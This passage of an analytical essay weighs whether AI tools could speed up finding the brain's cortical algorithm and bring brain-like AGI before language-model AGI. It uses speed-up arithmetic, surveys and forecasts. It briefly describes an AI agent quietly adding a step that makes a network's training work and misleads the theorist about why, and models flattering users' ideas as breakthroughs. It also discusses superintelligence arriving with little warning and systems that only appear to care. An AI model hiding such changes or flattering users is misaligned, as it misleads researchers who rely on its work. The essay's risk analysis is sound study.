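He hopes this will give theorists an advantage that Larry Abbott, a leading figure in the field, described almost two decades ago. Abbott argued that theorists can try out and reject equations much faster than anyone can run experiments. In practice, programming slowed them down. Many ideas stayed in notebooks because most would probably fail and weren't worth the trouble of coding, and theorists favoured models simple enough to code quickly. If it takes three months to code and reject a learning rule, a theorist can get through 12 in three years. At three days each, a theorist could get through 365 in the same time.

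DePasquale reports his experience and expectations, not a timed comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the search for the tuning equation took 45 minutes, which makes a large gain easy to believe. The gain seems to extend to solving equations. One of the seven neuroscientists who responded to the essay says that language models are nearly as good as the best physicists at solving hard equations, so insight into the problem will set people apart. Given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, this may understate the models' ability to solve equations.

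### Reading papers and having ideas

Reading was one of the first steps to speed up. In an early demonstration, Google DeepMind (2024) used Gemini to extract specific data from the most relevant of 200,000 papers within a day. A person who spent one minute on each abstract, eight hours a day, would need 417 working days just to decide which papers were relevant. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

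Another respondent to DePasquale is most excited about this step. Agents could help theorists rediscover older papers, notice when separate studies agree and dismiss ideas that conflict with the wider evidence. Theorists could then test a model against much of what the field has measured, not only the few experiments they know well. This could also save time in the lab, since nobody needs to repeat an experiment from 1987 if an agent can find the result. The respondent thinks experts still need to supervise, partly because AI systems sometimes refer to concepts that don't exist.

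There is less evidence that AI speeds up forming ideas. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, scientists used only 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions to generate ideas or hypotheses, although those interviewed considered this the most important activity for new discoveries. The low share doesn't prove that the models produce poor ideas, because an idea from one session may take fifty more to work out. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

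In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes building a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, because similar calculations turn up in all of them. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about. An A-B-C link between two areas of neuroscience could likewise be true but not worth an experiment.

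### Checking takes longer than writing

A third respondent objects that DePasquale overlooks a serious problem with code written by language models. A program may appear to test the theorist's idea but contain errors or hidden assumptions that don't show in the output. The respondent says this happens very regularly, and expects it to get worse if models revise their own code without a person involved.

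Suppose a theorist asks an AI agent for a network that learns by a local rule. Training is unstable, so the agent adds a step that rescales every connection using the average activity of the whole layer. The network now learns well, and the theorist credits the rule, although the added step uses information that no single connection in a brain would have. Finding this error could take longer than writing the program did.

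A respondent who runs a lab that builds scientific software is more optimistic. Everyone in the lab now has a paid Claude subscription, and the respondent reports that work gets done faster and better, and that meetings with trainees are less about debugging and more about ideas. The AI's mistakes also give trainees practice in judging science critically, but only when someone notices them.

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, covering scientists in general rather than theorists specifically. On average, the researchers said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. That means doing a 40-hour week's work in about 33 hours, or working about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the saved time goes back into research. But Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that of the scientists who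 save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The time savings are also the scientists' own estimates, and people aren't very good at judging how long a task would have taken them without help.

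A longer backlog can help a lab that has a good way of choosing what to test. With 200 hypotheses and time to test ten, it can pick better ones than a lab with only ten. But Codreanu and colleagues also found a tendency towards safer questions, which suggests that the extra hypotheses aren't always the riskier ones.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

DePasquale's huge gains in coding and the survey's modest gains overall are compatible. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets faster by a factor of

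speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 20 times faster the work that used to take 60% of a project's time. That work now takes 3% of the original time, and the rest still takes 40%. The project therefore takes 43% of the original time, which makes it about 2.3 times faster.

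| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 20 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 50 | 100 |

In the top two rows, a much better AI hardly helps. The difference between a factor of 20 and a factor of 100 matters much only when AI can speed up nearly all of the work.

The same thing happens inside a single project. The numbers below are invented, but like the evidence, they show large gains in reading, coding and fitting, and small gains in forming ideas and checking.

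| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 1 |
| Forming an idea | 8 | 6 |
| Writing equations | 6 | 1 |
| Coding | 16 | 1 |
| Fitting | 8 | 1 |
| Checking | 12 | 10 |
| Waiting for experiments | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Coding is 16 times faster, but the project as a whole is only 1.7 times faster. Without the experiments, the project would shrink from 60 weeks to 20, three times faster, and checking would take half of those 20 weeks. Better checking would then help more than any further improvement in coding.

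Anthropic estimates that if AI did everything except physical work, scientific output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take up about 40% of researchers' time. If everyone adopted current AI, the estimated increase would be about 2-fold in computing and statistics and 1.4-fold in chemistry. These figures come from an economic model, and nobody has observed such gains.

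Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2.5 times in a field where physical work takes 40% of the time. Anthropic's estimate may be higher because it measures output for a fixed budget, not the time one project takes. A lab that spends less on analysis can pay for more experiments and run them side by side. It would publish more each year, but each experiment would take just as long because mice wouldn't learn any faster. A search for a cortical algorithm can't always use the extra capacity, because the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be.

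### The share that needs new experiments

Suppose that human researchers would need 30 years to find the algorithm without AI, and that AI makes everything except experiments 20 times faster. If experiments account for 10% of those 30 years, the search would take about four years with AI. At 40% it would take about 13 years, and at 70% about 21. Increasing the speedup from 20 times to 100 times would save only about four months in the 70% case. Two people who agree about how much AI speeds up research could therefore still disagree by a factor of five about how long the search will take, if one thinks the answer is already in print and the other thinks the learning rule needs years of new measurements.

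The experiments most likely to matter are also among the hardest to speed up. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Automated labs can run some of these tests, but James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry experiment and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Researchers measuring how connections change as a mouse learns need a live mouse and have to wait for it to learn.

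AI could still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose the papers leave a dozen possible learning rules and each experiment takes six months. Testing the rules one at a time could take 11 experiments, or five and a half years. If an agent can design each experiment so that about half of the remaining rules predict one result and half predict another, four experiments are enough, which takes two years. Real experiments rarely give such clean answers, but even a partial improvement would reduce the time spent on experiments, which limits the pace of the research.

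Patrick Mineault, one of the neuroscientists in the debate over models that predict brain activity, has a more ambitious plan. In *Building AI Neuroscience*, an essay on the Amaranth Foundation's blog, Mineault (2026) notes that neuroscience is slow, with some projects taking a few dedicated people a decade. AI agents can test ideas about code or mathematics quickly and cheaply, but experiments on brains and behaviour are expensive. He therefore wants to move as much of the work as possible "from the world of atoms to the world of bits". Researchers would collect atlases and build digital twins, then return to real subjects to test specific hypotheses.

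Mineault uses "atlas" to mean a dataset so complete that it can be used to answer many questions its designers never thought of. His examples are the Natural Scenes Dataset of human brain scans, the Allen Brain Cell Atlas of gene activity and FlyWire, the wiring diagram of the fly brain. He thinks an atlas should be openly available and well labelled, with sample code, so that an agent can use it without asking anyone. He also thinks experimenters should plan it with the computational teams that will use it.

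The plan replaces many short waits for experiments with one long wait for an atlas. If an atlas takes five years to make and each experiment takes six months, the atlas saves time once it has replaced more than ten experiments that would have had to run one after another. It could easily replace that many if agents use it to answer thousands of questions. But none of Mineault's three examples follows connections as they change during learning, so the plan looks best suited to finding the cortex's architecture. To find the learning rule, somebody would first have to make an atlas of learning, using the same slow measurements that the plan is meant to avoid.

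### If the missing piece is an idea

Faster work may not help if the algorithm depends on an idea that nobody has had. DePasquale suggests that AI-guided searches can explore models that human intuition wouldn't reach. One respondent doubts this because language models learn from what people have written, so they probably share researchers' "theory-induced blindness" and are unlikely to produce an idea that seems wild to most humans. The respondent does think they can search the "not-too-crazy" solutions more thoroughly than humans can.

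AI may also narrow the view of human scientists. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that individual researchers who use AI gain influence while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. If thousands of theorists ask similar models what to try next, many will get similar answers. The matrix multiplication proof is some evidence against this narrowing, since AI reached an answer that many researchers didn't expect, although it had a proof checker to help.

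A missing idea limits the overall speedup just as a slow experiment does. Suppose finding the algorithm would take 10 years of waiting for somebody to have the right idea, plus 20 years of other work. If AI does the other work 20 times faster, the total falls from 30 years to 11, 10 of which are still spent waiting.

Whether AI can shorten the wait depends on where ideas come from. If they come from trying things out, faster coding should help a great deal. The respondent who praised AI's skill with equations says that much progress in computational neuroscience comes from playing with a model until one understands it, and that AI makes this far easier. But DePasquale argues that turning an idea into equations and then code forces a theorist to notice gaps in the reasoning, and that nights spent puzzling over a model's strange behaviour often lead to the real insight. Without that struggle,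 he fears, the field could become "prolific but shallow". He thinks trainees are most at risk. The respondent who warned about hidden errors thinks the problem goes beyond trainees, because career incentives already reward scientists for producing models instead of understanding.

Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is bigger. A field that produces models quickly also needs to be better at rejecting them. DePasquale recalls that the spectroscope, which identifies elements by their light, led scientists in the 1860s to propose many new elements. Helium was real, but it took decades to explain away coronium. One respondent thinks that neuroscientists with all the brain models they wanted would need stricter ways to decide which are useful. Another warns that a language model will flesh out any idea regardless of merit and let its user believe the idea is a breakthrough,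 so it may be wise to ask an honest colleague.

Even a search that fails to find the algorithm could be informative if it is fast and thorough. If agents tried every reasonable combination of published learning rules within a year, and none learned as well as a mouse does, theorists would have good reason to stop refining those rules and look for something stranger. At the old speed of three months per rule, finding that out could take them a whole career.

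## Would this bring brain-like AGI sooner, and before AGI built on language models?

Language models could bring brain-like AGI forward by several years, but AGI built on language models will probably arrive first. Brain-like AGI would come first if language models never reach AGI, as Byrnes expects. It could also come first if language models became good enough at science to find the cortical algorithm while still lacking other abilities that AGI needs.

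### Byrnes's forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes guesses that the next type of AI, which he expects to be brain-like AGI, will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", between 2030 and 2050, though he adds that nobody really knows. He defends 2030 as a possible date by pointing out that GPT-4 came only five years after 2018, when by his account language models didn't exist. It could also take until 2050, he argues, because a simple idea can go undiscovered for decades. He doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, given where researchers stood when he wrote.

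He doesn't expect language models to bring brain-like AGI much sooner. He argues that researchers have always had helpful tools, and he puts language models in the same category as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. He also says he's not sure he would care if language models did discover this new type of AI, because he worries mainly about what happens afterwards. But whether they discover it matters a great deal for when it arrives.

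Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before any impressive results. He expects theories of the cortex to produce, for years, only toy programs that existing AI outperforms at anything useful. Eventually one of the theories will produce something impressive, such as a program that helps with AI research in a way that language models can't. From that point, he expects only 0 to 30 person-years of work before superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take zero to two years of calendar time; fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run would produce both the first impressive system and the first superintelligence, perhaps in the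 same week.

Byrnes bases his reasoning on how the two types of AI learn. Language models gain a lot of ability quickly by imitating human text, but this makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. If an algorithm can reach human level from nothing, more training should take it further. Engineers could also give it more neurons than a human has, run it faster and make copies of it. Byrnes can't see what would keep such a system near human level for long.

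### Finding the outline and filling in the details

Byrnes expects the "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers to become useful only after people have the outline. They could then look up the brain's other tricks whenever they got stuck.

Filling in details this way is much easier than finding the outline, because someone who already has a program that learns a little can ask narrow questions. For example, if the program forgets old skills when it learns new ones, the programmer can look up how the cortex avoids this, add the mechanism and measure whether the program forgets less.

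Language models are already better suited to the easier task. Kosmos was right more often when it reported the literature than when it combined results, and Theorizer's safe laws held up better than its novel ones. A programmer with a working system could also check each suggestion automatically, so a wrong one would do little harm.

But speeding up the details saves little time if they would have gone quickly anyway. Suppose that at a human pace it takes 12 years to find the outline and one year to fill in the details:

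| | Years for the outline | Years for the details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Outline 1.2 times faster, details 10 times faster | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Outline 2.3 times faster, details no faster | 5.2 | 1 | 6.2 |

Even a tenfold gain on the details saves less than a year, while a modest gain on the outline saves almost seven.

Byrnes also counts his 30 person-years from the first impressive system, not from when researchers understand the outline. They might spend years in between on programs that impress nobody. The overhang would help most in those years, and he doesn't estimate how long they would last. The papers also contain little about how connections change in a learning animal, so the overhang may lack some of what a programmer would most want to look up.

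### Would everything fall into place?

In a reply to Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says it is possible but unlikely that researchers will get an outline of how the brain works and then be able to fill in the rest from the neuroscience literature, especially before AI can automate AI research. He argues that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, because a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model.

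Greenblatt expects the first capable versions to be very inefficient. They might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top human experts, and reducing that would take a lot of research. In the meantime, companies with big data centres could run these versions. So he thinks somebody with a much larger cluster will train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, which would give the world some warning.

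He also uses Go to estimate how long AI might take to pass through the human range. He measures skill in standard deviations, which describe how widely human players differ, and calls a player skilled at 2 above the median and an AI strongly superhuman at 7.5. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing. By his estimate, closing that gap would take 30 to 300 times more computing. For future AI that is matching top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate applied to the whole climb, the increase would be

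10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times

which nobody could buy in a week.

Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. He thinks this will happen while it is still obscure, because a system missing an essential part won't do anything that language models can't. In a note added in July 2026, he says that the usual story of language models becoming steadily more efficient over many years is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it's true, he attributes it to their reliance on data and computing, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share.

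Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation in the cortex must have been useful when it first appeared. If there are 20 such innovations, researchers who have found only some might build an AGI that is very expensive or no smarter than an unskilled person, then spend years finding the others. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

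The steam engine seems the better comparison for a search through the literature, because most papers about the cortex describe the finished product. Research on animals with simpler brains could help by showing which parts work without the others.

Byrnes once gave a slower estimate for part of the process. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) assumes that people have worked out the algorithm and estimates how long they would then need to turn it into well-tested industrial systems. He thought it plausible (a probability above 25%) that this would take less than ten years. He started from the seven years deep learning took to get from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019. He then cut this to between three and six years for building the software and hardware, because much of what people built for deep learning would carry over.

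The newer estimate of up to two years doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it covers a period that starts later, when a system is already impressive. Byrnes now expects researchers to do most of the work on efficiency while their programs are still toys. Coding agents make this more believable than it was in 2021, since they can turn a researcher's rough code into fast code in days.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether people could combine the two types of AI. Greenblatt expects developers to combine an early brain-like algorithm with imitation of human data, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a learner who hears something it doesn't understand learns more by asking what it means than by automatically repeating it. He compares brain-like AGI to DeepMind's champion Go program AlphaGo and its successors, and language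 models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that if this comparison holds, language models would be doing a substantial part of human work before brain-like AGI overtook the best humans.

### How Byrnes's view of language models has held up

By late 2026, putting language models in the same category as PyTorch had become hard to defend, because a language model had proved a famous conjecture. Language models also seem to be speeding up AI research itself, although the best evidence comes from one company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

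According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's main estimate was that a combined test score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current increase in speed. 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the speed from 1 to about 1.7.

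METR calls the 80% a guess, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. The true effect could therefore be much smaller than 1.7. Even then it would be large for a research tool, because it applies to the company's overall rate of progress and not just to the time its staff spend coding.

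In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used in 2023, but kept his main position. He compared language models to chess programs, which improve every year but will never take over the world. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he says that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He states this as an opinion without defending it, and admits that it's hard to turn into predictions about what future models will fail to do, which makes it hard for any particular achievement to prove him wrong.

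That post mainly argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text and much less from reinforcement learning, where a model tries problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. One way to compare the two is to count bits:

bits = log₂ (chance of success after training / chance before)

Suppose that imitation raises a model's chance of completing some task from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, a gain of about 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, a gain of only about 10 bits. Byrnes stresses that the last 10 bits still matter enormously in practice, because they turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

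Byrnes interprets the AI results in mathematics the same way. Mathematicians can understand them fairly quickly using concepts they already have, which he compares to being told a stranger's name. By contrast, a teenager who wants to reach the frontier of number theory has to spend years building new concepts. AlphaZero did something comparable when it surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after 72-hour training runs, but he doesn't think language models have done anything like that.

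He wrote this in July, four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mostly had a geometry problem in mind. That proof also extends an existing argument, so he could probably see it the same way. But his doubts would matter much less if the cortical algorithm also turned out to be a new combination of published ideas.

### Would a model that can find the algorithm already be AGI?

One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that AGI built on language models might exist before anyone had the cortical algorithm. A language model presumably has to become better than human researchers, perhaps much better, before it can invent a better type of AI, and a model that good could probably also improve language models.

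How serious this problem is depends on what the language model contributes:

| Role of the language model | Is it close to AGI? | What probably comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for human theorists | No | Uncertain, because the search still takes years |
| A specialist that excels wherever it can test its answers | Not necessarily | Possibly brain-like AGI |
| A researcher that needs no human help | Yes, or nearly | AGI built on language models |

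Language models have very uneven abilities, so a specialist model could in principle find a cortical algorithm without being AGI. For example, a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be unable to found a company and run it for ten years. But this route seems less likely than the recent successes in mathematics suggest. Proof checkers can verify results in mathematics, whereas the tests available for a theory of the cortex are imperfect, and some of the measurements it depends on may not exist.

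A fully automated researcher could overcome these obstacles by planning experiments and judging ambiguous results, but by the time one existed, Byrnes's competitor to brain-like AGI, AGI built on language models, would nearly have arrived. The company that owned the automated researcher would also have little reason to use it to study the cortex, because improving its own language models would be quicker and more profitable.

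Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, think such a researcher is close. They consider AI researchers superhuman roughly when a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

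They reached the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, if AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

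The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic. The group's forecasts also change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of their model then put less than a 4% chance on AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November. Since three months of news showed the model to be so far off, it could be wrong again, in either direction. But even if the new forecast is a few years too early, language models would still have a large lead over a search that hasn't yet found the outline of the cortical algorithm.

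*My research agenda and work* (2026) also says that the most likely route to an AI capable of taking control from humans is language models with extra systems that let them keep learning and manage their own plans. It adds that Byrnes's scenario could come first because of limitations in language models.

If language models stalled, the commenter who raised the ordering problem would see no compelling reason to expect anything much better within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Someone replied that computing on the scale of a human lifetime had only recently become cheap enough for researchers to run many experiments, but still put only about 20% on AGI within a decade if current progress stalled.

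The optimist in the online exchange about scattered findings was far more confident, and expected AGI by 2026 to 2028 even if language models stopped scaling, because developers would use the existing models to search neuroscience for whatever was missing. By late 2026 nobody had produced a working cortical algorithm, but this isn't a fair test of the forecast, because language models kept improving and developers had little reason to turn to the brain.

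Another commenter on Byrnes's essay cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. People might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain because biological networks work so differently from artificial ones. If this is right, finding the cortical algorithm would be a major advance for neuroscience but might add little to AI.

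### If human researchers would succeed in 2040

Suppose that human-paced research starting at the beginning of 2027 would take 13 years to find the cortical algorithm, ending at the beginning of 2040, near the middle of Byrnes's range. If language models do 60% of the work 20 times faster, the whole search goes about 2.3 times faster and takes 5.6 years, ending in mid-2032. If they do 90% of the work at that speed, the search goes 6.9 times faster and takes 1.9 years, ending in late 2028.

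The same calculation works for both ends of Byrnes's range. The 1.2× column uses the average speed-up implied by scientists' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

| Date at human pace | 1.2 times faster | 2.3 times faster | 6.9 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Mid-2029 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 2040 | Late 2037 | Mid-2032 | Late 2028 |
| 2050 | Early 2046 | Late 2036 | Early 2030 |

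The predicted date depends about as much on when human researchers would have succeeded on their own as on the speed-up from language models. Someone who expects success in 2050 at human pace and a speed-up of 6.9 times gets an earlier date than someone who expects 2040 and a speed-up of 2.3 times.

These dates assume that the amount of work is fixed and that progress doesn't depend on an idea that faster reading and coding won't produce. They also assume that the speed-up applies from the start of 2027 and stays constant, although AI will probably keep improving. Finally, they assume that the original forecast leaves out help from AI. Byrnes's forecast already includes language models as ordinary tools, so applying the speed-up to it counts some of their help twice.

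The 6.9 figure relies on the most generous assumption, that everything AI can't speed up, including experiments, would take only 1.3 of the 13 years. The learning rule probably depends on new measurements in living animals, which would make 2.3 more realistic.

The dates are also only for the algorithm. To get from there to AGI, someone would still have to write a reward function, replace the other brain structures that the cortex works with, and make the program run efficiently. Byrnes's estimates for the later stages range from almost no time to several years.

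In this scenario, the search would have to go 13 times faster to beat an AGI that arrives at the end of 2027, because researchers would have to fit 13 years of work into one. Even if AI did its part instantly, this would be possible only if less than 8% of the work could not be sped up. To beat an AGI that arrives at the start of 2032, the search would have to go 2.6 times faster. If experiments take up 40% of the time and can't be sped up, the search can go at most 2.5 times faster, which is slightly too slow.

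### Low computing needs and little warning

Byrnes hopes the search for the cortical algorithm keeps failing until people have a much better plan for making brain-like AGI safe, partly because he expects such AGI to need little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming chip could run a human-level system at human speed and could train one from scratch, although researchers would probably use ten or more powerful chips to save time.

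His 2021 post started from a much larger number, about 10²⁴ calculations, which is the total for 30 years of learning if a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ a second. He argued that this was too high, because nobody has to simulate neurons to run their algorithm. A laptop, for example, multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. In 2025, he guessed that training a brain-like AGI would take less than a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022, using GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ calculations as the reference point.

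One of the commenters on his essay put the price of 3 × 10²³ calculations at about $200,000. At that rate, the estimates work out as follows:

| Estimate | Calculations | Cost of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating 30 years of a brain | 10²⁴ | $670,000 |
| The commenter's figure for a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 |
| Byrnes's guess in 2025 | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 |

The guess is very uncertain because nobody knows the algorithm. Greenblatt's wasteful early version, at 1,000 times the commenter's figure, would cost $200 million, which only a large company or a government could pay. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to build brain-like AGI, and governments could watch every large data centre and still miss the group that built it. Byrnes also thinks regulating researchers who play with toy programs and post their results online would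 be close to hopeless.

The other reason is the lack of warning. If the new type of AI goes from an obscure program to superintelligence in two years or less, few people will have used it before it becomes dangerous, and its developers may still be testing it. Byrnes doesn't expect it to help much with making itself safe, either. He thinks that by the time it could contribute to safety research, it could easily invent superintelligence, which would be the easier task. Language models might help earlier, but here too he expects them to be only useful tools.

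Using language models to search for the algorithm could make this worse by leading to its discovery sooner and by making the overhang easier to use. An agent that had already sorted 100,000 papers could fill in the details as soon as somebody had the outline. If AGI built on language models comes first, the danger changes, because there would already be very capable AI that might help with safety or might itself be out of control.

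### Could the same tools speed up work on social drives?

One of Byrnes's hopes for safety also depends on neuroscience. Innate social drives, such as compassion and a wish to follow norms, make most people care to some extent about others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, AGIs similar enough to humans probably can too. But these AGIs would need good motivations, and nobody knows what code would produce those motivations. The code would go in the reward function, which a cortical algorithm doesn't include.

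*My AGI safety research* (2025) describes two rough plans. One is to directly shape what the AGI wants, for example by making it want to obey the law or invent a better solar cell. The other is to figure out how human social instincts work and build them, or something inspired by them, into the reward function.

Language models could help with the neuroscience in the second plan. An agent could collect findings on the small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting or aggression in rodents, much as LLantia collected what is known about cells in the fly brain. In one respect this is easier than studying the cortex, because an experimenter who turns on a group of these cells can see the effect in the animal's behaviour, such as a mouse attacking its neighbour.

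But reading may no longer be what holds this work back. By the start of 2025, Byrnes had published a sketch of how social drives might work in the brain, and he felt that more neuroscience was bringing diminishing returns. He spent the year trying to apply what he knew to AI, which *My AGI safety research* compares to wading through waist-deep mud. That work is mostly forming and checking ideas, and there is less evidence that AI makes people much faster at this.

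A reward function is also harder to score than a learning rule, which can be scored by how much the network learns. A candidate reward function for compassion might produce a system that cares about people or one that has learned to appear to, and a simple automatic test could give both the same score. The most convincing test would be to put the reward function into a brain-like learner and see what goals it develops, but that requires the cortical algorithm, which Byrnes hopes nobody finds yet. Researchers can test ideas on existing reinforcement-learning systems, though these may not respond to a reward function as a brain-like learner would.

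Language models would probably speed up the search for a cortical algorithm more than the work on making it safe. Suppose that, at human pace, the safety work would take 10 years and the search 13, so the safety work would finish three years earlier. If AI made both 2.3 times faster, that lead would shrink to 1.3 years. If AI made the search 2.3 times faster but the safety work only 1.2 times faster, people would have a working cortical algorithm about 2.7 years before they knew how to use it safely.
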